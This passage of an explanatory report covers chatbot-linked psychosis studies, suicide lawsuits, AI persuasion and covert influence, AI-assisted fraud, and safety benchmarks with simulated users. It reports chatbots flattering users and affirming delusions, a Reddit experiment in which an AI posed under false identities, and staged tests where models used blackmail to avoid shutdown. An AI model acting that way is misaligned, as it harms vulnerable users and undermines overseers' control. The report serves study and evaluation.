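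Of the patients whose psychosis had apparently worsened, 61% were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI and 18% of the ordinary users. Bergson and colleagues conclude that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. The difference may also arise because doctors ask new patients more questions and so write down more about their chatbot use.

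The team also sorted the 28 cases using a scheme by Torous and two co-authors, which describes four parts a chatbot can play:

- As a catalyst, it sets off psychosis in someone who was previously healthy (three patients).
- As an amplifier, it worsens symptoms that had already begun (18).
- As a co-author, it develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges (none).
- As an object, it is what the delusion is about (six).

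One patient fitted none of these descriptions. The scheme has not been clinically validated, and doctors' notes are often unreliable on whether symptoms began before the chatbot use.

Of the 28 cases, 24 dated from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. This is weaker evidence against the model than it may seem, because 57% of the study period came after the release, so an even spread would have put 16 cases there. Chatbots were also becoming more popular, and doctors had begun to hear about the problem, both of which could have raised the count.

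In 2023, Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned that chatbots might feed delusions. A Danish team he led later searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them. Eleven of these cases, or about one for every 4,900 patients in the search, mainly involved delusions. Others involved suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. Some patients used chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms.

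Both studies probably missed many cases, because they could find only what staff had written down. The Danish student's chatbot use would have remained a passing remark if nobody had read the newspaper article. Østergaard thinks the recorded cases are a small part of the total, though he also thinks greater awareness among staff explains part of their increase. Au Yeung and colleagues want doctors to ask about chatbots as routinely as they ask about drugs, including how much patients use chatbots at night and how they feel when they stop.

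Torous expected a wave of such patients after reading the news, but it never reached his clinic, and he considers true catalyst cases very rare. A small effect could still matter. Suppose that 25 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, and that chatbots raise this to 26. A clinic that normally sees 100 new patients a year would see four more, which nobody would notice. Among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, the same increase would mean 12,000 more people a year.

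### Four explanations

The published cases are compatible with at least four explanations, and more than one may apply to the same person. Chatbots may cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. They may trigger it in people already vulnerable because of, for example, their genes or previous illness. They may only shape the content of a psychosis that would have developed anyway. Or people who are becoming ill may turn to chatbots because they can't sleep or their friends have stopped listening.

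| Explanation | New cases as chatbot use spreads | Heavy users compared with similar people who don't use chatbots | After people stop using chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes the illness | More cases, including among people with no known risk factors | Heavy users fall ill more often, whatever their history | Many recover and stay well without long-term treatment |
| AI brings it on in vulnerable people | More cases or earlier ones, mostly among people with risk factors | Only vulnerable heavy users fall ill more often | Some recover, but lost sleep or stress can cause a relapse |
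| AI shapes its content | No more cases, but more delusions about AI | Both groups fall ill equally often, with different delusions | The illness continues, perhaps with a new theme |
| Illness increases AI use | No more cases | Heavy users are ill more often, but their symptoms came first | Little changes, and use falls once people recover |

No one has yet collected the evidence needed to fill in this table properly. The Vanderbilt study had comparison groups, but everyone in them already had psychosis, so it can't show whether chatbot users are more likely to develop it. A better study would follow people who have never had psychosis and record their sleep, drug use and chatbot use over time. It would need thousands of participants, because first episodes are uncommon.

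When patients recover after they stop using a chatbot, it is hard to tell whether stopping helped, because being in hospital changes so much else. Doctors took Ms. A off her stimulant, gave her antipsychotics and helped her sleep in the same week. A fairer test would give people with early psychosis the usual treatment and randomly assign half of them a plan for avoiding chatbots.

The history of earlier technologies supports the idea that AI shapes only the content of delusions. People had delusions about radio and television, and few would say that those devices cause psychosis. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (2026), a review, cites patients who felt that social media or their phones were reading their thoughts. But Torous sees a difference, because he can convincingly tell a patient that the television isn't talking to them, whereas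 a patient who believes a chatbot is talking to them is right about that much.

Mental illness and chatbot use can also increase each other. Dohnány and colleagues note that people with psychiatric diagnoses are more often isolated and lonely, which leads to longer conversations with chatbots, and that people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Researchers who found more mental illness among heavy users would therefore have to separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of loneliness.

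The evidence so far best fits the view that chatbots worsen or trigger illness in people who were already vulnerable. In the Vanderbilt records, amplifiers outnumbered catalysts six to one. Girgis similarly thinks that a chatbot seldom creates a strange idea but makes the user more certain of it, and that the rise from 99% to 100% conviction matters most. He also says that full psychosis is irreversible, which is hard to reconcile with the Danish student's recovery unless he means only that people remain at risk of relapse.

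### Lawsuits over the deaths of young users

A complaint gives the plaintiff's account and quotes the parts of the chat logs that support it. A court can order the release of the full logs and hear experts from both sides, but none of the suits described here has led to a finding on whether a chatbot caused a death.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the companion-chatbot company Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her son Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14. According to the lawsuit, he felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot named after a character in *Game of Thrones*, withdrew from his family and told chatbots about his suicidal thoughts. Garcia alleged that the company did not offer him help or alert her. Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports from court documents that he was messaging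 the chatbot just before he died and that it encouraged him to "come home" to it. The chatbot stayed in character, but without the rest of the log it is impossible to tell whether it was responding to a suicide plan or continuing a romantic role-play.

A federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed in May 2025, without deciding whether they were true. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle her case and four others from New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms weren't immediately available. Google had previously said it never helped design or manage Character.AI's models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026). The settlement means no jury will hear Garcia's case, but it isn't evidence for or against the allegations, because companies settle for many reasons, including cost and publicity.

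Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April 2025. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and continued the conversations even though he had made his intentions clear. In CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*, his father says that over seven months Adam mentioned suicide some 250 to 270 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,300 times. These counts don't show what ChatGPT said, since advice to call a helpline would also mention suicide. But if they are roughly right, OpenAI can hardly argue that the signs were easy to miss. The company has denied responsibility in court filings and says it has since trained ChatGPT to respond better to people at risk. The case was still pending in August 2026.

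Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, and his family sued OpenAI that October. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their allegations. The family says he had no mental health problems and had rarely used ChatGPT for anything but homework and hobbies. In January he asked it whether Stoicism was a cult. Over three months, his parents say, it led him from Stoicism to nihilism and reinforced harmful ideas about death. They also say that 23 days before he died he asked it directly about ending his life, and that it alerted nobody.

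IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports the allegation that ChatGPT began these philosophical conversations unprompted, which is hard to reconcile with the boy's opening question about Stoicism. The full log could show who raised the subject of death and how ChatGPT answered, but not what the boy would have done otherwise. The family says police investigators named the long philosophical exchanges as a contributing factor, but no court has tested that conclusion.

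The legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) filed the Habib suit together with two others, in which Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT gave them "AI-induced psychosis". Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes another suit, in which a man with bipolar disorder says that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he had shared with it. His claim seems easier to support medically, because he need only show that the chatbot made an existing illness worse. Hill and Works must prove that a chatbot set off an illness, which is the harder problem that Torous describes.

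### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in late 2025. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, and it still had more than 20 million monthly users when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Besides the lawsuits over teenagers, it had faced copyright claims over chatbots that imitated famous characters. Disney, which had sent it a cease-and-desist letter the year before, agreed to pay $20 million to license some of Character.AI's intellectual property.

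The company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a US business keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. It said it would close the platform if it found no suitable buyer. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running. Users' data will go to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

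## Evidence from campaigns, covert influence and fraud

Researchers can pay people to talk to a chatbot, but political campaigns, propagandists and fraudsters have to find people willing to listen, and those people can leave at any time.

### The price of a listener

Political scientists often divide persuasion into two steps, following John Zaller's 1992 work. A voter has to receive a message before she can accept it. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only acceptance, because every participant receives the message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, by Zhongren Chen and co-authors, found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign advertisements and also estimated what both steps would cost a campaign. The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of reaching one person divided by the chance that reaching them changes their mind.

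For advertising, the team started from an experiment in which a video increased support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by about five percentage points, measured a month later. It then asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of that effect would survive in a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip but can ignore. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The team used the lowest, which means one viewer in 2,000 would change their mind. Practitioners said 1,000 views had cost about $50 in the 2024 election, so each persuaded voter would cost about $100.

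To price the chatbot, the team recruited people in three ways and assumed that every conversation had the full five-point effect.

| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a site that pays people to answer surveys | $2.39 | $48 |

The published version of the paper gives a range of $48 to $75.

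The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because the team cut the advertisement's effect by 99% but didn't cut the chatbot's. If the advertisement kept 14% of its effect, the experts' median estimate, it would cost only about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, its cost would rise to between $340 and $530. Even with the 99% cut, advertising would cost $16 or less per persuaded voter based on Google's own figures, which go no higher than $8.10 per 1,000 views.

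Chen and co-authors made their choice because campaigns usually persuade very few people, experts tend to overestimate their effects, and someone typing replies to a chatbot is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to start. But the people who came from Meta engaged less than survey participants did. Of the 102 who chatted for $1, only 73 wrote more than one message, and counting only those 73 raises the cost per persuaded voter from $53 to about $73. In the same group's later experiment, newer chatbots were about 50% more persuasive than an advertisement, which would cut the chatbots' cost per persuaded voter by roughly a third.

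Recruitment costs are more informative than the final comparison. Getting someone to talk to the chatbot cost about 50 to 75 times as much as a YouTube view. Running the AI accounted for only about five cents of that, so cheaper AI would hardly reduce the total. Recruitment was also hard to expand. Fewer than 1% of the people who saw the paid advertisement on Meta had a conversation of at least two messages. If a campaign's chatbot talked to all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 active American users, the campaign would gain about 5,500 votes, assuming that people who change their mind about a policy also change their vote.

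### Does attention limit everyone?

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that chatbots persuade people in experiments but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these obstacles to limit good uses, such as helping people quit smoking, as much as bad ones.

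The argument works well for a campaign that has to compete for people's time, but it is much weaker for a company whose chatbot people already consult, or for a government that can tell such a company what to do. On the assumptions above, a campaign could pay about $2.1 million to show an advertisement to 42 million people and persuade 21,000 of them. If 50 million voters discussed politics with a slanted chatbot and it persuaded the same share of them, its owner would persuade 25,000 people at almost no extra cost and could try again the following week.

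The owner would face other limits. People ask chatbots mostly about other things, and users who notice a slant may leave for a competitor. Employees might also reveal what the company was doing. But Simon's second bottleneck, that settled views are hard to shift, may matter less here than in a campaign, because people often ask chatbots about questions they have no view on yet.

### Owners who change a chatbot's answers

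Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network X, provides the clearest documented cases. In February 2025, users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee, and the company removed the line. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and it started publishing the instructions.

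In July, Musk openly intervened in Grok's answers. The New York Times later reported that when Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. By the next day, Grok was naming low birth rates instead. The same week, Grok praised Hitler after xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and the company apologised.

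These cases show that an owner can change a widely used chatbot's political answers within a day by editing a few lines of text. Nobody seems to have measured whether users' opinions changed as a result. The public noticed these changes because they were crude. A slight bias in which facts a chatbot mentions would be much harder to spot, and the experiment with a slanted writing assistant suggests that it could still affect what people say they believe.

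Governments can impose a slant on chatbots by law. China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023, and Chinese chatbots commonly refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Because such a chatbot leaves out relevant facts, someone who relies on it may never see an argument they could evaluate.

### Covert campaigns and their audiences

Propagandists who don't control a popular chatbot have to find an audience, and most of those caught so far have reached few people. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including fraudsters, hackers and covert influence campaigns, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). OpenAI rates the influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for activity that stays on one platform, to 6. The cases below come from two of its 2026 reports,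 *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, and from its report on a campaign it calls "Tech and Tariffs".

| Campaign | Use of AI | Audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs", linked to China | Social media posts | No sign of spread beyond one platform | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, run at least partly from Russia | Posts promoting a supposed think tank | Few views for most posts, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers for each of several Telegram channels | Low 3 |
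| "Fish Food", probably from Russia | Comments for accounts on X and Telegram | Between 57 and more than 150,000 views for posts from one batch | High 3 |
| "No Bell", probably from Russia | Articles on African politics | Little on social media, but African news sites published some articles | Low 4 |
| "Trolling Stone", run from several countries | Articles and comments defending an alleged cult leader held in Argentina | Mostly single-digit reactions on Facebook, but regional news sites apparently published some articles | Low 4 |

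The "Fish Food" posts were a small natural experiment. An operator used one prompt to generate seven posts, and six accounts on X published one each. The most-viewed post came from an account with more than 600,000 followers and the least-viewed from one with 827. Since the same model wrote all the posts at the same time, OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI, which is what we would expect if Simon's argument is right.

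The two campaigns with the highest ratings reached audiences through real news sites. "No Bell" placed articles under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a political analyst with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in Norwegian research records, and his photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. The Burke Institute also tried to appear authoritative by listing famous academics as its experts, but 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI checked were copies of work published elsewhere. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another group that invented American residents and Chinese immigrants who would encourage an influencer to keep criticising the United States. In each case the operators looked for someone people already read or trusted, and the AI mainly saved them labour.

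The Breakout Scale measures how far material spreads, so even a high rating wouldn't show that anyone changed their mind. The reports also include only campaigns that OpenAI caught, and more skilful operators may avoid detection or use other companies' models. In October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. Some weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

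The campaign against Takaichi seems to have failed to persuade people. No video that OpenAI found on its YouTube channel had more than four views. But the user's other reports described "cyber special operations" that used hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, largely to try to silence critics of the Chinese government. Operators claimed to have spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was still alive. They also claimed to have provoked another critic, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. X had restricted his account by November 2025, although OpenAI couldn't confirm why.

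The user may have exaggerated these successes to impress superiors, but independent evidence supports parts of the account. In 2023, Voice of America reported on the false stories about Jie's death, and the US Justice Department accused Chinese officers of a similar campaign against dissidents. Harassment like this attacks people's control over their actions. It can work without a large audience or a convincing argument, as long as a few people become too frightened to speak or lose the means to do so.

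### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. From late 2024 to early 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to dispute it. Users award a "delta" to comments that change their view. Some of the AI's replies were generic, and some imitated comments that had earned deltas. For others, a second model first guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

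According to the team's draft paper, personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, and imitations of successful comments 9%. Human commenters earned one about 3% of the time. The one-point difference between personalised and generic comments fits the larger survey experiments, in which personalisation also added little.

The experiment was more realistic than a survey because people were discussing subjects they had chosen and weren't on their guard. But they had come to the forum to have their views challenged, so the researchers didn't have to win their attention. The human average also includes many hasty comments, which makes it a much lower bar than the debaters and fundraisers in the contest with experts. The AI also used false identities, claiming in different comments to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.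 Readers give such testimony extra weight, so part of the effect came from deception about who was speaking.

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them afterwards, and they complained to the university. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the ethics committee. No users had consented, but the researchers' instructions told the model that they had given informed consent. The researchers replied that disclosure would have ruined the experiment, that they had read every comment before posting it, and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The university formally warned the lead researcher, Reddit threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish, so the results exist only as a draft.

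An experiment like this might be the best way to measure covert persuasion, but it subjects participants to the kind of influence that cognitive security is meant to prevent. They couldn't inspect the influence because the researchers had hidden its source.

### Sound reasoning from a false face

Impersonation can succeed against someone who reasons well. The Arup employee at first suspected that the email asking for a secret payment was fake, but the deepfaked video call removed the doubt, and the employee sent $25.6 million to the fraudsters.

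Suppose that an employee in this position thinks the request has a 50% chance of being genuine, and that a genuine chief financial officer would appear on the call nine times in 10. If only one fraudster in 1,000 could fake the officer's face and voice, seeing them should make the employee 99.9% sure. If six in 10 fraudsters could do it, the same call should raise the employee's confidence only to 60%. The employee may have relied on the 99.9% figure after technology had made the 60% figure more realistic, as many careful people would have done in early 2024.

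This is still a loss of control over action. The employee meant to carry out an instruction from management but carried out one from thieves, with no practical way to discover during the call that the faces were fake. This kind of loss isn't new, since a forged letter can cause it too, but AI makes it cheap to imitate the evidence that people trust most, such as a daughter's voice on the telephone. These imitations also harm people who are never defrauded, because people now have less reason to trust a genuine call from a colleague.

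Some criminals combine false evidence with blackmail. In December 2025, the FBI warned about "virtual kidnappings", in which criminals demand a ransom for someone they don't hold and send altered photographs as proof that the person is alive. AI models have also used blackmail, but so far only in staged tests.

### How scammers use AI

OpenAI divides a typical scam into three stages: the "ping" makes contact, the "zing" stirs up emotion and the "sting" takes the money. A network it traced to Cambodia used AI in all three. The scammers bought social media advertisements for a fake dating service and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent the men to Telegram, where human workers took over with help from ChatGPT. A "mentor" then pressed each man to pay for a series of increasingly expensive tasks, ending with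 a final payment that the workers called the "kill".

The scammers also used ChatGPT to translate between the Chinese-speaking managers and the Indonesian-speaking staff and to write daily reports on how much each victim might still pay. The workers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. Another network posed as law firms that could recover money people had lost to fraud, and used ChatGPT mostly for translation.

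Neither case required superhuman persuasion. The scammers used AI for fluent language and cheap labour, and found victims through paid advertising. The attention bottleneck limits fraud less than it limits politics, because a campaign needs thousands of votes to swing an election, while the money taken from a few victims can pay for many advertisements.

### What the official figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first edition to separately count complaints that mention AI. Reported losses from internet crime totaled $20.9 billion in 2025, and complaints mentioning AI accounted for $893 million of that, or 4.3%.

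| | Complaints mentioning AI | All complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Number of complaints | 22,364 | 1,008,597 |
| Total losses | $893 million | $20.9 billion |
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.6 billion |
| Fraudulent business emails and calls | $30 million | $3.0 billion |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $19 million | $929 million |
| Extortion | $3 million | $122 million |

Fake investments account for most of the AI-related losses. The scammers use AI to carry on thousands of slightly different conversations and to make fake videos of celebrities or executives recommending a scheme. In "distress" scams, a caller imitates a relative in trouble, often with a cloned voice. These scams get far more publicity but accounted for a little over $5 million in losses.

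People aged 60 and over suffered 39% of the losses in complaints that mentioned AI and 37% of all reported losses, so there is little sign that AI has made fraud more concentrated among older people.

The true cost of AI-assisted fraud is probably much higher than $893 million. The FBI applies the AI label only if the complaint refers to AI, and a victim who was fooled by a cloned voice or a chatbot may never find out. Of the 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud whom the FBI contacted in 2025, 78% didn't know they were being defrauded, according to PPC Land. Others know but tell no one, which is why AARP, an organisation for older Americans, thinks the official totals are only a fraction of the real ones. A few large cases can also distort the figures. The Arup fraud, which took place in Hong Kong in an earlier year, cost almost as much as all the AI-related business fraud reported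 to the FBI in 2025.

The label can also include complaints about scams that used no AI. Someone who loses money on a fake "AI trading robot" will mention AI anyway, and some victims may blame a cloned voice when they heard a good human mimic. The FBI's breakdown by type of crime covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints and $799 million of the $893 million in losses.

Losses of all kinds reported to the FBI rose by 26% in 2025, or about $4.3 billion. Even if all the fraud labelled as AI-related happened because of AI, it would explain only about a fifth of that increase. The FBI didn't use the label in earlier years, so its figures can't yet show how fast AI-related fraud is growing. A rise next year could partly reflect victims getting better at recognising AI.

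## Tests that use simulated people, and developers' risk thresholds

Crime statistics and court cases come too late to help a developer decide whether to release a new model. Developers and outside testers therefore also test models on simulated users, which are language models playing the part of a person. A tester can run thousands of these conversations without recruiting anyone or exposing a person in crisis to a chatbot that might make the crisis worse. A simulated user can also bring the same problem to every model. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, points out that this allows comparisons that ordinary use doesn't, because real users' conversations differ.

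These tests measure how often a model flatters or manipulates, not how much it would affect a real person.

### How Spiral-Bench works

In the summer of 2025, the independent researcher Sam Paech published Spiral-Bench, a test of whether chatbots feed delusions. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, describe how it works:

1. The tester picks one of 30 opening messages, on subjects such as conspiracy theories, AI consciousness or a home-made scientific theory.
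2. Kimi K2, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, plays the user. Its instructions describe a "seeker", a curious and overeager person who eventually starts ranting about delusional beliefs.
3. The chatbot replies, Kimi K2 responds to the reply, and they continue for 20 turns.
4. A judge model, GPT-5, checks each reply for nine behaviours. Four are protective, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. The other five include flattery, harmful advice and treating a delusion as true.
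5. A formula turns the judge's marks into a safety score.

In the first results, GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, scored over 86 points and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4, according to The Decoder.

Kirgis and colleagues used a simpler measure in their version of the test. They rated the strength of each instance of a behaviour from 1 to 3, added up the ratings and divided by the number of turns. A chatbot that flattered the user mildly in 10 of its 20 turns and strongly in another five would score (10 × 1 + 5 × 3)/20, or 1.25, for flattery.

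Kimi K2 reacts to what it reads, so a chatbot that pushes back gets a different conversation from one that agrees. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) avoids this by using fixed scripts. Each of its 16 cases has 12 messages that escalate in four phases, and judge models score whether the chatbot confirms the delusion, helps with something harmful or steps in to protect the user. Every chatbot gets the same test, but the simulated user's messages don't change in response to its answers. *DelusionEval* has a similar weakness, because it replays messages that real people with delusions wrote to a different chatbot.

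### What newer models do

The largest test of this kind, which Transluce published in August 2026, covered 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026. These models had more than 50,000 conversations with 157 simulated users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours that the judge models checked for.

The newest models almost never endorsed suicide, and they reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* reports that Chinese models did worse overall. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so these rates don't show how often the models reinforce delusions in ordinary use.

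The remaining failures mostly occurred when a user asked for help with a task. Many models would write a story about a suicide even when details suggested that the suicide was the user's own, and some helped with farewell notes. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that replies increasingly combine a suggestion to seek support with the harmful material. A test that checked only whether the chatbot mentioned a helpline would count such a reply as a success.

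*DelusionEval* found similar progress at OpenAI but not at every developer. The table shows the share of replies with delusional content, such as endorsement of a delusion, and the share that helped with harm.

| Source of the replies | Delusional content | Help with harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o | 86.2% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 8.9% |
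| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning version | 70.0% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | under 1% |

GPT-4o's second try is a fairer baseline than the first row. *DelusionEval* deliberately selected harmful conversations, and a chatbot's replies vary, so even the same model would probably do better on a second try. GPT-5.4 still did much better than GPT-4o's second try. Larger models weren't always safer. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship behaviours, such as expressing romantic feelings for the user, in 27.0% of replies, twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

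Long conversations made some of these failures more common. When the team added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) found that models correctly criticised delusional claims presented on their own but affirmed the same claims in conversation. Telling a model to be honest made it push back, but within a few turns it agreed again. The experiment was small and mostly on one model, but its results fit the evidence from real transcripts that a chatbot tends to stay consistent with what it has already written.

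How well a model does also depends on what you think a chatbot ought to do. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic et al., 2026) tested 15 models on the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated month, from a stressed and isolated user who was slowly becoming psychotic. Four trained raters judged the replies. On day 3, Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested that the user might have a mental health problem, and it told the user to step away from the chatbot on 28 of the 30 days. GPT-5.1 Instant first raised the possibility on day 7, but it never told the user to step away and instead offered itself as a source of support. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, never treated the messages as signs of illness.

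Sterna and colleagues consider Haiku's response premature. Someone who has merely slept badly might feel dismissed and look for a more agreeable chatbot, but someone close to a breakdown might need that advice on day 3. A script can't show which is more likely, because the simulated user keeps writing no matter what the chatbot says.

A team of psychologists and psychiatrists used published cases to create "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn user who becomes convinced that the world is a computer simulation. According to Futurism's *Certain Chatbots Vastly Worse For AI Psychosis, Study Finds*, the team rated GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro as high-risk, but not GPT-5.2 Instant or Claude Opus 4.5. Luke Nicholls, who led the study, concludes that reinforcing delusions is a preventable failure and not an inherent property of the technology. The differences between models of about the same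 age support this.

### Manipulative design and harmful arguments

"Dark patterns" are design tricks that steer users against their own intentions, such as a hard-to-find cancel button. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested for the chatbot equivalents. It gave 14 models 660 standalone prompts written to provoke six kinds of behaviour, and three judge models assessed the replies.

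| Behaviour | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Changing the meaning of a text when asked to summarise or rephrase it | 79% |
| Trying to build a friendship that keeps the user coming back | 77% |
| Producing harmful material | 55% |
| Presenting itself as a person | 35% |
| Favouring its own developer's products | 29% |
| Flattery | 13% |

The average was 48%, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Producing harmful material on request isn't really manipulation of the user, but excluding it only lowers the average to about 47%. The prompts were designed to provoke bad behavior, so these figures are weak evidence of how the models behave in everyday use. Companies have since replaced all 14 models.

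The low rate of flattery owes much to the test's design. In Kirgis and colleagues' 20-turn conversations, even ChatGPT-5, the less sycophantic model, flattered the user nearly once per turn. The two teams defined flattery differently, and a single prompt gives a chatbot much less to flatter than a long conversation does.

Other tests measure whether a model will argue for harmful claims on request. In the Attempt to Persuade Eval, from the research organisation FAR.AI, the model under test tries to persuade a second model, which plays a person with little initial belief in a claim. A third model judges whether each message was an attempt to persuade. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) explains that the test counts attempts because even an unsuccessful one can be a sign of harm. For example, a model that will argue for joining a terrorist group is useful to a recruiter even if most people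 ignore it.

In August 2025, four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, argued for conspiracy theories almost every time they were asked. On clearly harmful topics, even the most cautious model tried to persuade in about a quarter of cases. FAR.AI told the developers, and newer versions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made far fewer attempts, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) later found that attempts by GPT and Claude models had fallen to nearly zero on extreme topics such as radicalisation, but that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

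The staged scenarios in which models have resorted to blackmail typically offered it as a way to avoid being shut down or replaced.

### Simulated users, fallible judges and suspicious models

A simulated user can be unrealistic in basic ways. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) tells the model playing the user that it is a real person with a body, limits it to two to four short sentences and requires it to end every sentence with a punctuation mark. Someone who hasn't slept for six nights may not write like that. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, got into an ambulance and arrived at the hospital, apparently while chatting with ChatGPT-5 the whole time. ChatGPT-5 responded positively and showed no sign of detecting anything odd.

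Results also depend on which character the simulated user plays. In Tim Hua's *AI Induced Psychosis: A Shallow Investigation*, Claude Sonnet 4 did well with Hua's own characters, although it had done badly with the seeker character in Spiral-Bench. A developer could therefore make a model look safe by testing it only with characters it handles well.

Transluce tried to make its simulated users more realistic with help from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies analysed real chats and shared anonymised patterns in how people talk about their mental health, but not the conversations themselves. This should make the simulated users' messages more lifelike, but it doesn't show that a model would treat a real person the same way. *SimAI* (2026), which builds simulated users from psychological theory, leaves open whether results from simulated vulnerable users carry over to conversations with experts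 playing patients or with real users.

Judge models also make mistakes. The judge in *DelusionEval* matched human labels 77.9% of the time. Several models scored well below 22%, which would be unlikely if the judge had wrongly flagged 22% of harmless replies. The team had set the judge's cutoffs to avoid false alarms, so most of its errors were probably harmful replies it missed, and the true rates may be higher than the reported ones.

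Human graders aren't a perfect standard either. The two in Kirgis and colleagues' study agreed only moderately on how strongly each behaviour appeared (a correlation of 0.41), and each agreed more with the judge model than with the other grader. They disagreed partly because the line between warmth and flattery is unclear.

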